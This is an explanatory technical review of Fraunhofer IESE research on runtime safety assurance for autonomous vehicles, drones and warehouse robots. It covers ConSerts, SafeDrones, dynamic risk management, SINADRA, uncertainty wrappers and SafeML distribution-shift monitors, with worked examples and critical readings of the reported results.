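The hazard is a gap smaller than $d$. The team gave it ASIL D, the strictest integrity level in ISO 26262. The team then derived five requirements from a fault-tree analysis. Four guard against errors in the terms of the formula, such as underestimating the follower's braking distance, and the fifth covers a truck that fails to keep the calculated gap. The trucks monitor the two speeds and the communication delay, and every other variable takes its worst-case value.

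At 80 km/h, the permitted communication delay of 300 milliseconds accounts for 6.7 metres of the gap. If the follower can count on only 6 m/s² of braking while the leader might manage 9.81 m/s², the difference adds about 16 metres. Reich and colleagues note that road surface and load affect braking, so monitoring these could shorten the gap more than their refinements of the speed measurement do.

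The exercise shows that engineers can trace every condition in a ConSert back to a term in the formula and from there to a hazard. A reviewer can follow the same chain to look for gaps. But the team worked through only one function for two trucks, limited the analysis to their motion along the road, and did not measure how much effort the method saves. Having a second team derive the same monitors with conventional tools would have been a useful comparison.

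### SafeDrones

ConSerts can't express how likely a failure is. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou et al., 2022) added probabilities in a prototype of an "executable" DDI, whose failure models run during operation. Researchers at the universities of Hull and Cyprus led the work, and Schneider was one of the twelve authors.

SafeDrones starts from a fault tree in which a drone fails if its propulsion, battery or processor fails. Sensor readings update the estimate for each part. The propulsion and battery models are Markov models, which describe a part as moving between states, such as charge levels, with given probabilities. For the processor, the expected time to failure falls as the temperature rises:

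$$\text{MTTF} = \text{MTTF}_{\text{ref}} \cdot \exp\left[-\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{1}{T}\right)\right]$$

MTTF is the mean time to failure, $E_a$ is the activation energy, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. The team assumed an MTTF of 1,000 hours at 29 °C and an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts. At 60 °C, the formula gives an MTTF of about 340 hours.

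The team tested the software on a DJI Matrice 300, a commercial drone with four rotors, while it located electricity poles from a height of 50 metres. SafeDrones read the battery level and processor temperature once a second and recommended an emergency landing if the estimated probability of failure exceeded 0.9. The estimate stayed below this threshold throughout a 750-second flight without faults. In the second scenario, the team simulated a battery fault at 250 seconds, which cut the charge from 80 to 40 percent, and an overheating processor at 400 seconds. The estimate crossed the threshold at 500 seconds.

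The 0.9 is best understood as an alarm setting, which the team says safety experts should choose for each mission. It is probably not the chance of a crash during the flight, because the calculation assumes a mission of about 800 hours. At the reference temperature and with a constant failure rate, the processor has a 55 percent chance of failing within 800 hours but only a 0.02 percent chance within 750 seconds. If the 0.9 did refer to the flight, landing at that point would be much too late. The battery model has only four charge levels, so the estimate jumps whenever the charge crosses a boundary, even in a healthy drone.

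The trial shows that a drone can carry such models and combine several faults into one estimate in time to act on it. The team simulated the faults and assumed perfect monitoring, so the trial can't establish that the estimate is accurate. The team also didn't compare SafeDrones with a simple alarm for sudden loss of charge, which would have gone off at 250 seconds. They planned to extend the method to groups of drones and to add SafeML, a monitor for machine learning components. The current documentation for SafeDrones also covers drones with eight rotors and electric aircraft that take off vertically.

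### Managing models across manufacturers

In 2018 Schneider and Trapp proposed the B-Space, a framework for managing many runtime models together. Trapp developed most of the concept. The B-Space is a virtual counterpart of the real world, made up of models of individual machines, of joint tasks such as a platoon, and of whole industries. Some of these models would control machines within milliseconds, while others would plan minutes or hours ahead or help engineers learn from years of field data.

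The two authors wanted models that covered more than one machine, because each digital twin mirrors a single machine and a collection of them would miss the hazards that arise between machines. ConSerts cover only a small part of the B-Space, mainly the immediate safety of joint tasks. Nobody had built a complete B-Space, and the authors limited their discussion to industries such as farming, where manufacturers already follow common rules. They thought getting companies to agree might be the most important challenge.

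Trade secrets are one reason agreement is difficult. A supplier can remove confidential details from its DDI, but those details may matter. If a truck's two speed measurements come from different suppliers that use the same chip, neither shortened DDI needs to mention the chip, and the manufacturer will wrongly treat the measurements as independent. Schneider and Trapp suggested a protocol that traces connected services back to any parts they share, but it would work only if the suppliers disclosed those parts.

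The recipient of a DDI also has to trust whoever issued it. The ODE format can record the level of trust in the issuer, but somebody still has to set that level. A digital signature could prove where a DDI came from, but not that its safety argument is correct.

A common format can also split into incompatible versions. Wei and colleagues found that all five assurance-case tools they examined, each advertised as supporting SACM, supported version 1.0, although the considerably different version 2.0 had replaced it in 2018. Version 2.0 had no graphical notation of its own, which made writing models tedious and error-prone. *Development Framework for Longitudinal Automated Driving Functions with Off-board Information Integration* (2019) uses an XML-based language for the demands and guarantees in a DDI, which at that point dealt mainly with safety requirements.

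### Safety evidence for vehicle updates

Fraunhofer IESE is now working on a similar problem for cars that receive new software throughout their lives. On 2 December 2026, the institute announced its part in Mod2SDV, a new project with industry, in *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw. The partners want to determine automatically which safety evidence remains valid after a software change and which tests engineers need to repeat. To do this, they plan to make safety documents machine-processable and run many of the tests on digital twins connected to real vehicle parts. Jan Reich says manufacturers should not have to recreate the entire safety verification for every update.

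Schneider and colleagues had similarly called in 2015 for tools for DDIs that trace the effects of a design change. Mod2SDV applies the idea within a vehicle's development process, where engineers can review the result before an update reaches vehicles on the road. This avoids the hardest part of the DDI proposal, which would require machines from different companies to evaluate each other's safety information automatically.

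## Dynamic risk management and the monitoring of machine learning components

A ConSert determines which guarantees a system can currently give, but not how much safety the situation requires. A car with a worn brake is far more dangerous behind a lorry on a motorway than in an empty yard. In dynamic risk management, the system keeps assessing both its own capabilities and the current risk, and adjusts its behaviour to them.

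The framework grew out of dynamic safety management, which Trapp, Weiß and Schneider illustrated with a single car in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018). The car uses monitors and safety models as it drives, so that it can change its own settings without becoming unsafe. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019), Weiss and Trapp argued that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost under strict worst-case assumptions. Schneider, Reich, Rasmus Adler and Peter Liggesmeyer extended the idea to groups of machines from different manufacturers in their 2024 overview, republished as a book chapter in 2026. They call the framework a vision for organising various methods, which each industry would have to fill in for itself.

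### One cycle in an automated car

The system repeatedly monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using shared knowledge. Software engineers call this cycle MAPE-K. Suppose an automated car is catching up with a slow lorry on a wet motorway.

The car first uses its sensors to detect the lorry, the rain and the state of the brakes, and it may receive more information from roadside equipment or other vehicles. Dynamic capability assessment then determines what the car can still guarantee, for example by evaluating ConSerts. It also checks whether the car is still within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. In heavy rain, the car might be able to guarantee only that it detects obstacles within 80 metres.

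Dynamic risk assessment treats the car as a black box and estimates how likely a hazard occurring now would be to end in an accident, and how severe that accident would be. The estimate covers the manoeuvres the car is considering, such as overtaking a lorry or staying behind it. It may also let the car continue with a fault that would otherwise force it to stop. For instance, a failed sensor on the left matters little while the car is driving beside a crash barrier on that side.

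The planning step, dynamic risk control, searches for behaviour that keeps the risk acceptable with the least loss of performance. In this example, the car might stay behind the lorry and widen the gap. The normal driving function carries out the plan, and the cycle starts again.

Both assessments depend on perception, so uncertainty about one camera's output can lower the car's estimated capabilities and raise its estimated risk. Schneider and colleagues warn that engineers have to divide this overlap carefully between the two assessments. Otherwise the car could react twice to the same problem.

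Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* describes a more modest version of dynamic risk management, in which engineers complete the risk analysis during development and the system only chooses among configurations they have prepared. ConSerts fit this version well, but estimating risk on the road goes beyond it.

### Adjusting the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe driving, in 2017. Reich's team used the model's formula for following another vehicle in their work on the truck platoon. Schneider and colleagues propose that dynamic risk management adjust the formula's otherwise fixed settings, such as the braking rates, during the journey, while the normal driving function keeps applying the rules.

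They give no figures, so the values in the following table are illustrative. Both cars travel at 100 km/h. The follower reacts within one second, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Basis for the settings | Follower brakes at no less than | Leader brakes at no more than | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst case | 5 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 75 m |
| Car confirms good brakes and a dry road | 7 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 49 m |
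| Car also predicts that the leader will not brake hard | 7 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 28 m |

The reduction to 49 metres depends on the follower's own brakes and the road surface, which engineers can monitor comparatively well. The further reduction to 28 metres relies on a prediction of how hard the driver ahead will brake, so the gap could be 21 metres too short if that driver brakes at 9 m/s² after all.

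Engineers can limit this danger by letting the estimate change a parameter only within a range they have justified beforehand. They can also use the estimate only to widen the gap, so that a mistake usually causes a delay instead of a crash. Schneider and colleagues cite design patterns from 2022 that add safety margin in this way when perception is uncertain. But the gain in speed that motivates dynamic risk management comes from narrowing margins.

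Fixed limits can fail too. In *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024), Patrick Wolf of Fraunhofer IESE describes a car that is keeping the RSS distance when the vehicle ahead swerves around a broken-down truck at the last moment. With the fixed settings in the table, the car would need 117 metres to stop but would have only about 75. In his other example, an off-road vehicle brakes for an obstacle on a slope, loses traction and may roll over, so hitting the obstacle could be less dangerous than braking. Both examples are reasons to use a system that assesses the wider situation, though Wolf adds that its decisions would still rely on uncertain perception.

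### Estimating risk with SINADRA

In *A Conceptual Safety Supervisor Definition and Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Systems* (2017), Patrik Feth, Schneider and Adler proposed a safety supervisor, a separate channel that monitors the main function and intervenes when its behaviour becomes too risky. The supervisor needs a measure of risk, and a common one is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A gap of 30 metres closing at 10 m/s gives a time to collision of three seconds.

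Feth (2020), in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, developed a way to assess collision risk during operation, with measures of severity and controllability. The measures had to work in any situation, so they left out the road layout, weather, traffic rules and how road users react to each other. Reich and Trapp added these factors in 2020 with SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment).

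SINADRA uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Suppose a car in the next lane may pull in front of the automated car. In this invented example, its driver does so with probability 0.30 if a slow lorry is blocking the way and 0.02 otherwise. The camera is 90 percent sure that it sees a lorry, so

$$P(\text{pulls in}) = 0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.272$$

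If pulling in on a wet road leads to a collision with probability 0.10, the overall risk is about 2.7 percent. If there is certainly no lorry, and pulling in on a dry road leads to a collision with probability 0.02, the risk is 0.04 percent, or 68 times lower. Time to collision would be the same in both cases if the cars had the same positions and speeds.

Experts can estimate the probabilities, or engineers can learn them from data. For a 2021 master's thesis at Kaiserslautern, a student trained a network to predict lane changes from recorded motorway traffic.

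A reviewer can inspect every table in a small Bayesian network, which is an advantage over a deep neural network. But even correctly implemented software will miscalculate the risk if a probability is wrong or the network lacks an important cause. Integrity levels offer little help with such errors because, as Schneider and colleagues explain, the measures behind them address faults in carrying out specified behaviour, whereas risk assessment helps to define which behaviour is safe. The conventionally built last layer therefore remains necessary.

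### Uncertainty wrappers

SINADRA needs a measure of how reliable the camera is. One way to increase confidence in the camera is to improve the neural network itself. Adler, Akram and colleagues, including Schneider, surveyed this approach in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019). They screened 885 papers, kept 43, and found ten recurring challenges and 54 methods, but no established set of good practices. They excluded systems with a separate safety channel because a network failure in such a system need not be critical.

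In 2019, Michael Kläs of Fraunhofer IESE and his colleagues introduced a different approach, the uncertainty wrapper, which surrounds a finished model and estimates the chance that the model's current output is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) lists three sources of uncertainty that the wrapper addresses: how well the model fits its task, the quality of the input, and whether the model is operating within its intended scope.

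For input quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree, as *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) explains. The tree sorts inputs by factors such as rain or darkness until each branch contains cases with similar error rates. Engineers then calculate an upper limit on the error rate in each branch at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose a sign detector makes no errors on 1,000 independent test images in one branch. At 99 percent confidence, the upper limit is

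$$1 - 0.01^{1/1000} \approx 0.0046$$

or 0.46 percent. The limit is honest about the amount of evidence, but it also shows how expensive strong evidence is. A limit of one error in ten million images would require about 46 million test images without a mistake.

Using a component outside its intended scope is a separate source of uncertainty. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a detector for German stop signs in a car that crosses into France. The chance of leaving the scope also grows over time, as authorities redesign signs and streets change. If that chance is 2 percent, and engineers count every output outside the scope as wrong, the total uncertainty in the example rises from 0.46 percent to about 2.5 percent.

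Schneider and colleagues admit that the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the system would take protective action too frequently. As a remedy, they point to *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), in which Groß, Kläs and colleagues combine estimates from successive images. If each of three images has a 10 percent chance of misleading the detector, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead it is only 0.1 percent. But errors in consecutive images of one sign in the same fog are not independent, so the true benefit is smaller.

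Groß and colleagues test such estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They separate out the part of the score that comes from overconfidence. Overconfidence matters for safety because an estimate that is too low suppresses an alarm the system needs.

### How SafeML measures unfamiliar data

Koorosh Aslansefat, Yiannis Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced SafeML in 2020 to compare the data a model receives in the field with its training data. During development, engineers store the distribution of each feature for each class. In operation, the monitor collects a batch of inputs and measures the distance between their distribution and the stored ones. If the distance is slightly above a threshold, the monitor can request more data. If it is far above, the system can switch to a human operator or another fallback.

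One of SafeML's measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose five training images have brightness values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and five field images have values of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Forty percent of the training images have values below 30, but none of the field images do. No other point has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.4. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values have moved on average, is 20.

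Five images are too few to justify an alarm, because two random samples of five from the same source differ by at least 0.4 about 87 percent of the time. With 100 images in each sample, the chance of such a difference is less than one in a million.

In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) addressed how to choose the sample size and threshold. Schneider co-authored this paper and the two follow-up studies below. The team trained classifiers on safe, moderate and dangerous driving in the CARLA car simulator. They calculated statistically that they needed 91 samples and raised this to 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. For their main classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.019 for correctly classified data and 0.083 for misclassified data. They based the initial threshold on the misclassified data, then raised it in small steps to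 reduce false alarms.

The monitor separated good batches from bad ones reasonably well for moderate driving but much worse for dangerous driving, where it would matter most. The test was also easy, because good batches had at least 80 percent correct answers and bad batches had none. Most real failures would fall in between. Another limit is that a batch takes four seconds to fill, and a car at 80 km/h covers 89 metres in that time.

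### From an alarm to an estimate of uncertainty

A yes-or-no alarm gives a risk model little information. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) therefore converted the distance into a value between 0 and 1. They damaged images of German traffic signs, measured the distance and the error rate for many batches, and fitted a curve to the results. A system could then apply a stricter limit on this value near a school than on an open road, or pass the value to an uncertainty wrapper as its estimate of scope compliance.

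The team calibrated the curve with artificial fog and frost and tested it on batches of 50 images with the same or different damage. It raised an alarm when the estimated uncertainty exceeded 0.5. A batch counted as bad if the network misread more than half of its images. These are the results for one of the six distance measures, Cramér–von Mises:

| Damage in the test images | Bad batches caught | Bad batches missed | False alarms |
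|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Motion blur and poor focus | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The monitor still caught most bad batches when the damage was new, but about half of its alarms were false. Each test had only 8 bad batches, so the rates are rough. The paper reports no false alarms for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure with fog and frost, but its counts there imply 12 bad batches instead of 8, so that result is doubtful.

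The new method did much better than SafeML's older fixed threshold. At a stricter setting, it caught 109 bad batches with the Cramér–von Mises measure, while the old threshold caught none. The counts again imply different totals, 132 and 104, but the difference is too small to explain the result.

Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, applied the same principle to share price forecasts. They fitted a curve relating the Wasserstein distance to the forecasting error, then flagged periods in which the distance implied an unacceptable error. Of 24 periods for Google and JP Morgan, the method flagged exactly the six in which the error exceeded the chosen limit. This result is limited evidence for the method, because the periods came from the validation data used to fit the curve and the team had excluded shares whose prices showed no shift. Even so, one JP Morgan period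 had a smaller distance than another but more than twice the error.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Distance from the training data is only indirect evidence of an error. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* shows this, perhaps unintentionally. The institute gave a traffic-sign network photographs of house numbers, and the estimated uncertainty rose from at most 0.11 to between 0.88 and 1.00. It then gave a person detector street scenes from a different collection, and the estimate rose from at most 0.15 to between 0.43 and 0.47. The monitor clearly detected both changes, but the street scenes still contained people for the detector to find, and the demonstration did not measure how many the detector missed. With an alarm limit of 0.5, the monitor would have accepted every batch of street scenes.

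The opposite mistake, a missed alarm, is more dangerous. SafeML evaluates images in batches, so one strange image among 50 can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by no more than 0.02. SafeML may therefore miss that image, even if it contains the only child on the road. It also measures each feature separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. A wrapper assesses individual images and can catch some of these cases, if engineers thought of the relevant factor.

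Recent work has done more to extend SafeML than to resolve these problems. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still describes choosing the threshold as a challenge. It also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) connects SafeML to a wider calculation of a system's safety, which is closer to what dynamic risk management needs. In engineering simulation, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that a model may report low uncertainty for an unfamiliar input and make a large error on a familiar one.

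### Warehouse robots and road vehicles

The most complete application of the framework is a study with Hitachi on mobile robots that share a warehouse with people. According to *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022), by Reich, Schneider and colleagues, existing systems either keep robots and people apart or stop a robot when its path crosses a worst-case danger zone around a worker. The team combined ConSerts with SINADRA so that a robot could take the actual situation into account, for example by using a worker's current task to estimate where they are likely to go.

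Fraunhofer IESE reports a predicted 20 percent reduction in the robots' movement time when people and robots move in similar directions. The gain appears there because the actual closing speed is far below the worst case. If a robot at 1.5 m/s follows a worker who walks at 1.2 m/s, the gap closes at 0.3 m/s. A worst-case rule has to allow for the worker turning round and approaching at 1.6 m/s, which gives a closing speed of 3.1 m/s.

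A 20 percent reduction in journey time would allow up to a quarter more journeys in the same driving time. However, Fraunhofer IESE evaluated the concept in simulation, and the figure measures efficiency, not how often the robot would wrongly predict that a worker will keep walking.

In Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), Adler said the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. Road traffic was harder, and Fraunhofer IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York were still adapting the method to robotaxis and motorway driving in a project called LOPAAS, due to end in June 2024.

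A separate project applies the method to pedestrian zones. *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, a project description from the robotics laboratory RRLab in Kaiserslautern, sets out the lab's plans with Fraunhofer IESE to test risk prediction in simulation and on a real autonomous shuttle bus. It contains no results from the bus.
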